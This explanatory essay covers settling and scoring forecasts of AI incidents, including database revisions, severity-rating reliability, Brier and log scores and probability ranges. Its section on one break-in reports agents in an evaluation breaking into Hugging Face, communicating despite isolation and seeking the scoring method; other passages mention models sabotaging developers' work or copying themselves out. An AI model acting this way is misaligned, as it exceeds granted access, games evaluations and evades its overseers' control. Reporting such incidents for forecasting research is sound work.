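A data vintage is the state of a database on a given date, before later additions and corrections. The AI Incident Database files each incident under the date of the event, even if editors learn of it much later, so the counts for past years keep growing. The counts can also fall, because editors may remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the AI Index's series, warns that its figures may differ from the database's latest ones because of such changes.

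Two published counts for 2025 disagree. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews went through every entry for the year and found 346, while the AI Index's figure is 362. A forecast of "more than 350 incidents in 2025" would be correct only by the AI Index's count.

The database's running totals don't show how many incidents happened in a given year, because they count incidents by date of entry. Editors added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), and 148 from May to July, according to a later *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The editors are adding incidents faster, but some of those incidents may have happened in earlier years.

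Not every discrepancy comes from the date of reading. The modellers mentioned above counted 215 incidents for 2024, against the AI Index's 233. They cite the AI Index's figure, so they were working after its publication and should have found more incidents, not fewer. They don't explain the gap. The likelier cause is that they merged the list of incidents with a separate file of risk labels from MIT, which would have dropped any incident still without a label. Their seven risk categories add up to exactly 215. The labelling of 2023 incidents had probably caught up by then, and their total for that year is 149, the same as the AI Index's.

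A small difference in the baseline can greatly change the increase reported in a headline. The same modellers forecast 1,250–2,500 incidents for 2030 and describe this as a 6- to 11-fold increase from a baseline of 215. From the AI Index's 2025 figure of 362, the increase would be about 3.5- to 7-fold. Forecasting the absolute number of incidents avoids this problem.

The OECD's series has changed more drastically. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its machine-learning classifier with language models, and it has been reclassifying earlier records to match. The data behind the long-range projections described earlier showed more than 500 incidents and hazards in one month of late 2023. Stanford HAI's chart, which runs to January 2026, never exceeds 435 a month. The chart leaves out hazards, which explains part of the difference, and the reclassification may explain more. Anyone who used the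 old series to forecast the monitor's 2026 count relied on figures that the OECD has since been revising.

A forecast of a count should specify the database, the date of reading and any filters, as in "the number of incidents dated 2027, with or without risk labels, in the AI Incident Database's public snapshot closest to 31 March 2028". The scorer should save a copy of that snapshot. A later snapshot would give a fuller count but delay scoring. The base-rate forecast should use counts taken after the same delay. A count for 2027 taken in March 2028 should be compared with the count for 2026 as it stood in March 2027, because by 2028 the editors will have had an extra year to add incidents from 2026.

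### When reporting becomes compulsory

New laws may change what these records include. Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

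These laws will probably have little effect on the total for 2027, since they cover few companies and few kinds of event. They can have a larger proportional effect on counts in rare categories. If the press uncovers two cases a year of a model sabotaging its developer's work, and compulsory reports reveal four more, the count triples without any change in how models behave. Reports that an agency doesn't publish won't affect a database built from public documents.

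Compulsory reporting will also leave gaps, because a developer's logs may be incomplete or corrupted, as Paeth and colleagues point out. A forecaster who wants figures that are comparable across 2026 and 2027 could count only incidents that the press reported independently of any compulsory filing, though it will sometimes be hard to tell whether a report was independent. The OECD also plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. The terms of a forecast should say what happens if the source changes its method during the year. One sensible rule is to use the old method if the source still publishes results from it, and otherwise to void the forecast.

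### How far experts agree on severity

Severity is harder to record than a date or a death. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how consistently people and language models rate it. The tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database by severity, cause, type of risk and risk level under the EU's AI Act. For the pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and classified each one. They rated the severity of each incident for ten types of harm, so each reviewer gave a hundred severity ratings.

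MIT measured their agreement on severity with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. To calculate it, take the gap between the two reviewers' ratings of each item, square it, and average the squares. Then work out the average that would result from pairing the two reviewers' ratings at random:

kappa = 1 − (actual average squared gap ÷ average squared gap under random pairing)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because of the squaring, a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement.

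Suppose two reviewers rate ten incidents from 1 (minor) to 4 (severe), and each gives five 1s, three 2s and two 4s. They agree on eight incidents. On the ninth, the first reviewer gives a 4 and the second a 1, and on the tenth these ratings are reversed. The squared differences between their ratings total 18, or 1.8 per incident, while pairing their ratings at random would give an average of 2.58. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1.8/2.58, or 0.30, although the reviewers agreed on 80% of the incidents. If both disagreements had been between a 1 and a 2, kappa would have been 0.92.

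MIT's reviewers reached 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level, which count as "fair" and "moderate" agreement on a conventional scale. A figure of 0.31 can come from many modest disagreements or from a few drastic ones like those in the example. Drastic disagreements are worse for forecasters because they can leave the number of severe incidents in doubt. The two imaginary reviewers each found two severe incidents but agreed on only one of them, so after discussion they could settle on a total of one, two or three.

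The real reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus rating for every item. MIT used these ratings to test eight language models. Several models matched or beat 0.31 on severity. On the EU risk level, four of the eight scored below zero, which is worse than chance. MIT then tried clarifying its instructions, using wording drafted by one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With the clarified instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on all five classifications. It was also the most consistent, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent, Claude Haiku 4.5.

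These results are encouraging but weak evidence. MIT used the same ten incidents to revise the instructions and to test them, and it treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. The benchmark was also lenient. A model only had to agree with the consensus as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other before their discussion, and they had not agreed very well on severity.

A forecast such as "at least 20 severe incidents in 2027" therefore depends heavily on who rates the incidents. Thresholds based on deaths, injuries or sums of money are safer. Forecasters who still want to use the tracker's ratings should specify in advance which model, instructions and file date they will use. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a new model and revised instructions, so the number of severe incidents in 2025 may change even if no one adds or removes a record.

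### One break-in, three verdicts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Here is how a judge might apply three forecasts for 2026 to this event, assuming that nothing else relevant happened that year.

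| Forecast for 2026 | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system will enter another organisation's computers without permission. | Yes | The agents got into Hugging Face. Their motive and the setting don't matter. |
| An AI system will enter another organisation's computers without permission. Tests do not count. | No | The agents were taking part in a test. |
| An AI system will pursue a goal of its own against its operator's intentions. If the judges cannot establish whose goal it was, the forecast is void. | Void | Learning the scoring method could be the agents' own goal or a means of doing well at the task they had. |

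A forecaster who gave each of these a 10% chance was badly surprised by the first, was right to doubt the second, and gets no score for the third.

The "no" is the most uncomfortable verdict, because whoever excludes tests probably wants to keep out laboratory demonstrations, and this test ended with a break-in to a real company's systems. The rewritten version of Toews's forecast in the previous section has the same flaw, since it would not count a model that copied itself to an outside computer during an experiment. Atherton and McGregor's rule is better. They exclude failures that "remain inside testing" and accept security cases in which an AI system gains actual unauthorised access, so the break-in would probably qualify for their database. The judge should still rule "no" on the forecast as written and recommend a better clause for next year, because changing the wording after the event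 would mean making a new forecast while already knowing the outcome.

METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But under the database's rules for campaigns, a single operation with common actors and a common target normally counts as one incident.

### A procedure for settlement

These steps would suit a forecaster with a list of ten or twenty forecasts and a few willing colleagues.

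1. On the cut-off date, save copies of the sources, including the database file.
2. Have two people who made no forecasts settle each item separately, without seeing the stated probability. A judge who knows that the author gave 95% may read a doubtful case more kindly, or more harshly.
3. Ask both judges to quote the words of the forecast and the passage in the source that decided the matter. A third person rules where they differ.
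4. Settle a partial outcome as "yes" if it meets every condition and as "no" otherwise. A comment can record how close it came.
5. Void a forecast only on grounds listed in its terms. Publish the reason, together with the verdict the judges would have given if they had had to choose.
6. Publish the verdicts before anyone calculates a score, and allow 30 days for appeals. An appeal should rest on evidence that was public by the cut-off or on a misreading of the terms. Someone new should hear it, and that decision should be final.

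The fifth step guards against omissions that make a forecaster's record look better than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and only six happen, which makes her seem overconfident. If she gets two of the four events that didn't happen voided, her record becomes six out of eight, or 75%, which is close to her stated 80%. Readers who can see the provisional verdicts on the two voided events can include them in the count again.

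Many authors grade their own forecasts. Toews graded his strictly, but readers can't know in advance whether other authors will do the same. A self-grading author can ask an outsider to regrade a random sample of the forecasts, along with every close call decided in the author's favor, and publish how often they disagreed.

Evidence will sometimes arrive too late. A court may find in 2029 that a chatbot contributed to a death in 2027. If the forecast required a report by March 2028, the original verdict on the forecast was correct and should stand, with a note about the court's finding. People mostly reopen the cases they care about, and a record corrected only in those cases is harder to interpret than one with a fixed cut-off. The drawback is that the record will then contain a verdict known to be wrong about what happened.

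### What half credit does to a score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Some graders enter a partial outcome as 0.5. Forecasters then get the best expected score by stating the probability that the event fully happens plus half the probability that it partly happens, rather than the probability that it happens.

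Suppose a forecaster gave ten events a 90% chance each, and seven happened. The seven successes score 0.01 each and the three failures 0.81 each, for an average of 0.25. Someone who answered "50%" to everything would have scored the same. If a generous grader reclassifies two of the failures as partial successes, each of them scores (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 instead of 0.81, and the average falls to 0.12, about half what it was.

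Half credit also rewards people for forecasting near 50%. A forecast of 50% normally scores 0.25 whatever happens, but if the outcome is recorded as 0.5, it scores a perfect 0.

Half credit does more harm if forecasters know about it beforehand. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that an event will happen in full, a 40% chance that it will happen in part and a 20% chance that it won't happen at all. She gets the best expected Brier score by forecasting the average outcome, 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. But 60% is neither her probability for the full event (40%) nor her probability for at least part of it (80%), so nobody can check it against how often either one happens. If she had made two separate forecasts, at 40% and 80%, readers would have known what she believed.

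### What wrong settlements do

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of label noise, meaning wrongly recorded outcomes. It cites error rates of 1–5% for a system that settled questions automatically using an AI search tool. The error rate could easily be higher for forecasts that depend on a severity rating.

Suppose judges are wrong about 5% of the events that happened and 5% of those that didn't. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of a set of events a 90% chance, the judges will record only 86% of them as having happened. This is 95% of the 90% that happened (85.5%) plus 5% of the 10% that didn't (0.5%). Similarly, they will record 14% of the events given a 10% chance as having happened. The judges' mistakes therefore make the forecaster look overconfident at both ends of the scale.

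Wrong verdicts distort scores most under the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower scores are better. A 99% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.01, but if a judge wrongly records a "no", it scores 4.61, as much as hundreds of correct 99% forecasts combined. With 5% of verdicts wrong, a forecaster who rightly believes that an event is 99% likely can expect a score of 0.28 if she says so. She can expect a better score, 0.22, if she instead says 94%, which is how often the record will show a "yes" but not how likely she believes the event is.

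Paleka and colleagues work out a general case, in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share *e* of the verdicts is wrong. An honest forecaster then has an expected log score of 0.5 + *e*. A forecaster who never goes below some floor *t*, or above 1 − *t*, does best with

*t* = 2*e* ÷ (1 + 2*e*)

That means staying between about 2% and 98% if 1% of verdicts are wrong, and between about 9% and 91% if 5% are wrong. The gain is small in this case, from 0.550 to 0.545 at a 5% error rate, because most of the probabilities are far from 0 or 1. Forecasters of rare AI incidents mostly give low probabilities, where the distortion is greatest. If events have a true 1% chance of happening and 5% of verdicts are wrong, about six in every hundred events will be recorded as having happened, and five of those six will be mistakes.

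In practice, errors are unlikely to be so symmetrical. Judges who rely on press reports will miss real incidents more often than they accept false ones, at least for harms out of public view. If they miss one in ten and accept no false ones, events with a 90% chance will appear to happen 81% of the time. The scorer can estimate the error rate from how often the first two judges disagree, though this won't count mistakes they both made. It also helps to calculate the scores again with the disputed verdicts reversed, to see whether a forecaster's standing depends on the judges' choices as much as on the forecasts.

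## Scoring a single probability for a yes-or-no forecast

After the judges have published their verdicts, the simplest score is the number of forecasts that came true. It is the only score available for a list without probabilities, such as the State of AI Report's. It can't show calibration, because it doesn't take into account how confident the forecaster was. If eight out of ten forecasts came true, that is about what to expect from someone who was 80% sure of each one, but a bad result for someone who was 99% sure.

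A hit rate also rewards safe predictions. Someone who lists twenty kinds of incident, each with a 5% chance, and predicts that each one won't happen can expect 95% of those predictions to be right. Gneiting and Raftery classify the hit rate as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that forecasters can't expect to gain by misstating their beliefs but won't always lose by it. A person who is 60% sure can say 100% and expect the same hit rate.

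### The Brier score and the absolute error

The Brier score of a forecast is (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

To see why the score is proper, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and states *q*. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

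She can't change the first term on the right, which depends only on *p*. The second term is zero if she states what she believes and positive otherwise. If she exaggerates by saying 100% when she believes 70%, this term worsens her expected score by 0.3² = 0.09, from 0.21 to 0.30.

Without the squaring, the score is the plain gap between forecast and outcome, and the proof fails. The expected absolute error is

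*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*)

which is a straight line in *q*, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, point out. If *p* is above one half, the line slopes down and the best answer is 100%. If *p* is below one half, the best answer is 0%. With incidents, everyone who wanted a good score would say 0% for anything less likely than not, and readers could no longer tell a 2% risk from a 40% one.

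### The log score

The log score is −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.357 if the event happens and 1.204 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.693 either way. This score is also proper. The expected score is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and its slope is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The slope is negative when *q* is below *p*, zero when they are equal and positive when *q* is above *p*, so the expected score is lowest at *q* = *p*.

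When the probabilities of independent events are multiplied, their log scores add. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, notes that a set of independent events therefore gets the same total whether the scorer treats them separately or as one combined outcome, and that no other score has this property.

### A year of ten forecasts

Suppose a forecaster called Dana publishes ten forecasts in January, and five of the events happen.

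| Stated probability | Happened? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.040 | 0.223 |
| 80% | No | 0.640 | 1.609 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.090 | 0.357 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.090 | 0.357 |
| 60% | No | 0.360 | 0.916 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.160 | 0.511 |
| 30% | No | 0.090 | 0.357 |
| 20% | No | 0.040 | 0.223 |
| 5% | No | 0.003 | 0.051 |
| **Mean** | | **0.152** | **0.471** |
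| Mean for always saying 50% | | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Dana did better on both scores than the person who always said 50%. But the 80% forecast that failed accounts for 42% of her Brier total. If the event had happened, her mean would have been 0.092 instead of 0.152, so the second decimal place means little on a list this short.

Both means are hard to interpret directly. Raising e to the power of the mean log score, −0.471, gives 0.62, so the geometric mean of the probabilities Dana gave to what actually happened was 62%. For the Brier score, Kučinskas and colleagues propose a Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the mean score, expressed as a percentage. Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%, perfect foresight gives 100%, and Dana gets 61%. The index is different from the percentage of forecasts she got right. Someone who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every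 event that didn't would be on the right side every time and have an index of 51%.

Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, then corrected this in March 2026 after readers objected. For a single forecast, the index amounts to the absolute error and rewards exaggeration in the same way. They found that with ten independent forecasts, the best strategy was already very close to reporting the probabilities one believes. The index is therefore safe for reporting an average, as long as the scorer takes the square root after averaging.

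Platforms define these scores differently, so Dana's figures may not be directly comparable with theirs. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and Dana would get about 0.30. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes log scores with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

### When the two scores disagree

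Suppose two other people are on the same side of 50% as Dana on all ten forecasts, but one is always barely confident and the other is always nearly certain.

| Forecaster | Hit rate | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 51% or 49% | 80% | 0.244 | 0.681 |
| Dana | 80% | 0.152 | 0.471 |
| Always says 99% or 1% | 80% | 0.196 | 0.929 |

The hit rate doesn't distinguish between them. The nearly certain forecaster ranks second by the Brier score, but last by the log score, where they do worse than someone who always said 50%. A failed 99% forecast receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, which can't exceed 1, and 4.61 under the log score, which has no upper limit. If someone says 0% and the event happens, the log score is infinite, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterward.

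The scores also differ on more ordinary errors. Bosse (2025), in *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, simulated a million events with a true probability of 70%. Forecasting 85% or 55% worsened the mean Brier score by about the same amount, 0.022 or 0.023. The mean log score worsened by 0.072 for a forecast of 85% but only 0.047 for 55%. According to MacKay, the Brier penalty for a small error is the same at every probability *p*, while the log penalty is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). The log penalty for an error of one percentage point is therefore about five times as large at 5% as at 50%.

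Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many forecasts, so the choice of score has to depend on what the forecasts are for. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from scoringrules, explains this choice in terms of readers who each take a precaution if the probability of an incident exceeds some threshold, which might be 5% for one reader and 50% for another. Readers lose something if they act and no incident happens, or if they don't act and one does. Every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of such losses. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%.

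There is a good argument for the log score where readers would act on small probabilities of severe harm, because it distinguishes those probabilities more sharply. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.998, but log scores of 4.61 and 6.91. Metaculus prefers log scores for this reason, since it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. The argument for the Brier score is that one forecast, or one mistaken verdict, can't outweigh all the others. For an annual list of ten or twenty incidents with probabilities mostly between 5% and 95%, the Brier score is the better headline figure. The log score should appear beside it, and a large disagreement between them usually means that one or two very confident forecasts were wrong. Paleka and colleagues also recommend reporting both, along with calibration. Forecasters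 should agree on the headline score before the year begins and avoid forecasts of 0% and 100%, as Metaculus does by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

### Skill against a base-rate forecast

Beating someone who always says 50% is easy, because most people know that some incidents are likelier than others. A better comparison is a base-rate forecast, which uses only the frequency of similar events in the past. The usual summary is a skill score:

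skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean score ÷ baseline's mean score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. Against the 50% baseline, Dana's Brier skill score is 1 − 0.152/0.25, or 0.39.

Suppose that in January Dana's colleague had looked up how often events of each kind had happened in the past and used the approximate rates as forecasts. The colleague gave 70% to each of the seven events that Dana had put above 50%, and 10% to each of the other three. Five of the seven happened and none of the three did, so the base-rate forecast scores (5 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.146. Dana's skill against it is −0.04, which means she did slightly worse than someone who had only looked up past rates. She has no evidence yet that her adjustments helped, but the gap is small enough to be luck.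 If her failed 80% forecast had come true, she would have been ahead, with a score of 0.092 to the colleague's 0.106.

The colleague has to set the base rates, and the records they come from, in advance. Otherwise Dana could pick whichever baseline gives her the highest skill. Half of her ten events happened, so a single base rate calculated from the outcomes would be 50%, and her skill would rise back to 0.39.

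Even with a fixed baseline, Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper. The problem is worst when skill is calculated for each forecast and then averaged. Suppose the base rate is 10% and Dana believes the probability is 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the baseline scores only 0.01, and dividing by such a small number magnifies Dana's error. She would get the best expected skill by saying about 0.5%. Dividing her mean score for the whole list by the baseline's mean score greatly weakens this incentive, and for the Brier score the incentive approaches zero as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting one mean from the other, which here puts the baseline ahead by 0.006, avoids the problem because Dana can't influence the amount subtracted.

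### Why different lists give different scores

A forecaster who knows the true probability *b* of an event can expect a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for one with a 5% chance. A forecaster with a mean score of 0.05 on a list of rare incidents may therefore know less about them than Dana knows about the events she forecasts.

Mixing likely and unlikely events on the same list doesn't solve this. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others, and scores about 0.125. A second knows only the base rate for the rare events but reduces the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, and scores about 0.10 overall. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) score, although many readers would much rather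 know which rare disasters were coming.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average score by avoiding uncertain ones, even those whose exact probability they know. With a mean of 0.152, Dana should expect to worsen her average by adding any event with a true probability between about 19% and 81%. If she states anything between 40% and 60%, her average will get worse whether or not the event happens. A team writing an annual report could improve its score by dropping the questions its readers most want answered.

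Some researchers try to correct for difficulty statistically. To compare language models with superforecasters, the benchmark ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score on that question, then adds back the average difficulty, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering entirely different ones, so the comparison depends on how good the difficulty estimates are. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it is the superforecasters' organization, but the objection is sound. Annual incident lists would have far too few forecasters per question to estimate difficulty well. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from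 different sets of events. Two authors with overlapping lists can still compare their scores on the questions they share.

### Scores relative to other forecasters

If several people forecast the same events, the scorer can subtract the average of the others' scores from each person's own. This reduces the effect of a question's difficulty, because a hard question worsens everyone's score about equally. Suppose Dana gave 80% to the event that didn't happen, and two colleagues gave it 60% and 40%. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, so Dana's is 0.38 worse than the average of the other two. Metaculus does the same with log scores, but reverses the sign and multiplies by 100, which would give Dana a Peer score of about −90.

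The forecasts being compared must have been made at about the same time, because someone who answers in October knows more than someone who answered in January. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) handles this by comparing each forecast with the median of the 11 that other people had made just before it. An author who publishes alone could ask a few colleagues to fill in the same list in the same week, or record prediction-market prices on the day of publication.

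A good relative score isn't strong evidence of insight, because a forecaster can get one by copying the average of the other forecasts. In the example, that average is 60%. A fourth person who copied it would have scored 0.36, better than the three forecasters' mean of 0.387. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone who copies the average never scores worse than the others' mean Brier score. The fairer test is whether a forecaster scores better than the combined forecast.

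Organisers who use relative scores may also be tempted to award a prize for first place, which removes the incentive for honesty that a proper score provides. Sempere and Lawsen simulated 10,000 tournaments of ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain forecast to 0% or 100% were the most likely to reach the top five. Equally skilled forecasters who reported their true probabilities were the least likely, behind even a group of unskilled forecasters. An annual list has about ten questions, so a contest on one would mostly reward gambling.

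### How a forecast should change during the year

A forecast that something will happen "by 31 December" should usually fall as quiet months pass, because less time is left. If the chance per month is constant and the January probability is *p*, the probability with a fraction *f* of the year remaining is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

| Date, with no event so far | January forecast of 20% | January forecast of 60% | January forecast of 90% |
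|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 1 April | 15% | 50% | 82% |
| 1 July | 11% | 37% | 68% |
| 1 October | 5% | 20% | 44% |
| 1 December | 2% | 7% | 17% |

The low forecast falls almost in a straight line, while the high one stays high for months and then drops steeply. A forecaster who cut 90% to 45% at midyear, because half the year had passed, would therefore have cut it too much.

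The table gives a starting point, which other evidence can raise or lower. Months without an incident are also evidence that the monthly chance was lower than the forecaster thought, which is a reason to go below the table's figure. Delayed reporting is a reason to stay above it. If incidents take a month to become public, a forecaster on 1 October knows only that nothing had happened by the end of August. The outcome for September through December is still unknown, so the 60% forecast should stand at 26%, not 20%.

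### Which version to score

Suppose Dana gives 60% in January, follows the table exactly, and the event never happens. Her January forecast scores 0.36. If she publishes a new version each quarter, the four scores average 0.196. If the scorer averages her score over every day of the year, she gets 0.149, which is less than half her January score, even though she has learned nothing except the date.

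People who join late gain even more, because Good Judgment Open gives no Brier score for days before a person's first forecast. Someone who joined on 1 October and gave the same probabilities as Dana from then on would average 0.015, a tenth of Dana's score. The site's relative score reduces this advantage by comparing each person with the crowd on the same days and multiplying the difference by the share of days on which that person had a forecast. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes another remedy, in which the organisers gave latecomers the other forecasters' median score for each day they missed.

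Daily averages can also reward dishonesty if an event ends the question early. In an example from Sempere and Lawsen, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now and otherwise won't happen that year. The average covers only those two weeks if the event happens, but it also includes fifty weeks when the answer is already clear if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by saying 74% at the start. The remedy, which Metaculus uses, is to give each day the same fixed weight, whenever the question ends, and to count zero for the days after the event. Since zero is a perfect Brier score, an early event makes everyone's average look good, so the scorer should compare it with a baseline's average calculated in the same way.

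For annual incident forecasts, the main score should come from the January version, because readers plan their year around it and every author's January forecast covers about the same length of time. Quarterly versions are worth scoring separately to show how quickly the author responded to news, but four versions of one forecast share one outcome, so they don't count as four tests. A daily average suits a platform whose users want a current probability every day. Both quarterly and daily revisions should be compared with the January forecast reduced according to the formula, since revisions that don't score better than that add nothing beyond adjusting for the time that has passed.

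## Scoring a range of probabilities, such as "60–75% likely"

The Brier and log scores each take a single probability, but many forecasters of AI incidents publish a range. Failure-First, for example, gives 60–75% to three of its revised predictions for 2027. Scoring such a forecast requires deciding what the range means.

The forecaster may have an exact number in mind, such as 70%, and have published only the band it falls into on a fixed scale. She may be unsure of her number and think anything from 60% to 75% is plausible. She may believe the evidence doesn't justify any single number, in which case statisticians say she holds an imprecise probability. Or the range may run from the lowest to the highest number given by the members of a team.

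Even a plain "70%" can be a range. Mitchell and Ferro point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* that a rounded probability stands for every number that rounds to it. If a forecaster rounds to the nearest 10%, "70%" covers 65% to 75%.

### The low end, the midpoint and the high end

The simplest method is to take one number from the range and calculate its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome.

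| Number taken from 60–75% | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (low end) | 0.1600 | 0.3600 |
| 67.5% (midpoint) | 0.1056 | 0.4556 |
| 75% (high end) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

If the event happens, the low end of the range scores more than two and a half times as much as the high end, so the scorer has to choose a convention before the outcome is known. Each of the obvious conventions has a fault.

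A score based on the midpoint doesn't depend on the width of the range. A forecast of 50–85% has the same midpoint as 60–75% and gets the same score, so a forecaster can widen the range equally on both sides to look more modest without affecting the score.

If a range were scored by whichever end is closer to the outcome, every forecaster who cared about the score would say "0–100%", which would score a perfect 0 whether or not the event happened. The forecast of 60–75% would score 0.0625 if the event happened and 0.36 if it didn't.

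A strict scorer might use whichever end is further from the outcome, so that 60–75% scores 0.16 or 0.5625. Suppose Dana, the forecaster from the previous section, believes that an event is 70% likely. Her expected scores are:

- 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.5625 = 0.281 if she states 60–75%
- 0.7 × 0.1225 + 0.3 × 0.5625 = 0.255 if she states 65–75%
- 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.210 if she states 70%

Raising the low end improves her score if the event happens, and lowering the high end improves it if the event doesn't, so she does best by narrowing the range to 70%. That is good if she has a single number in mind, but the strict convention also lowers the score of anyone who publishes a sincere range.

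Averaging the Brier score over the range has the same effect, but weaker. It adds one-twelfth of the range's squared width to the midpoint's score, which is 0.002 for 60–75% and 0.010 for 50–85%. Dana would still score best with a single number, though she might not notice the difference.

### A band on a fixed scale

A range is easiest to score if the forecaster has an exact belief and has to pick a band from a scale set by someone else. Mitchell and Ferro studied this case because weather services publish the chance of rain in bands. They call a score proper if forecasters expect to do best by choosing the band that contains their belief, and they prove that the Brier score, when applied to the midpoint of the chosen band, is proper only if all the bands are equally wide.

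Suppose a scale has a 60–75% band followed by a 75–85% band. Their midpoints are 67.5% and 80%, and a forecaster should expect a better score from the band whose midpoint is closer to her belief. Halfway between the midpoints is 73.75%, so if Dana believes 74%, she should expect a better score from the 75–85% band, even though her belief falls in the 60–75% band.

Mitchell and Ferro derive a replacement. For a band from *a* to *b*, with *y* as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

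(*y* − *a*)(*y* − *b*)

The 60–75% band scores 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 if the event happens and 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 if it doesn't. The 75–85% band scores 0.0375 or 0.6375. Someone who believes the probability is exactly 75% expects a score of 0.1875 from either band, so the better choice now switches at the boundary between the bands, as it should.

This formula equals the midpoint's Brier score minus a quarter of the squared width, so it subtracts more for wider ranges. That is harmless if the forecaster can't choose the widths. But a forecaster who can choose them can again score a perfect 0 by answering "0–100%", so the formula is useless for authors who make up a new range for each forecast.

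Mitchell and Ferro tested the midpoint method on real rain forecasts from Britain and Australia by working out which bands a forecaster seeking the best score would have published. The choice of scoring method made no material difference to the measured skill, but the midpoint method would have led the forecaster to publish the wrong band about 5% of the time at Heathrow and 11.5% of the time at Perth, for forecasts made 12 hours ahead.

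### Words that stand for bands

Confidence labels are names for probability ranges. Two of the best-known scales are those of the American intelligence agencies, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

| Label | American intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
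| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

The intelligence bands meet without overlapping, so Mitchell and Ferro's formula can score them. Scoring each band at its midpoint could reward the wrong label, because the bands have different widths. For example, an analyst who believed 79% would expect a better score from "very likely" than from "likely", the correct label.

The IPCC's bands overlap. An event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", so a scorer who reads "likely" can't tell which part of the band the IPCC meant. One reasonable solution is to assume that it used the strongest label it could justify, which narrows "likely" to 66–90%. The scorer should announce that assumption beforehand.

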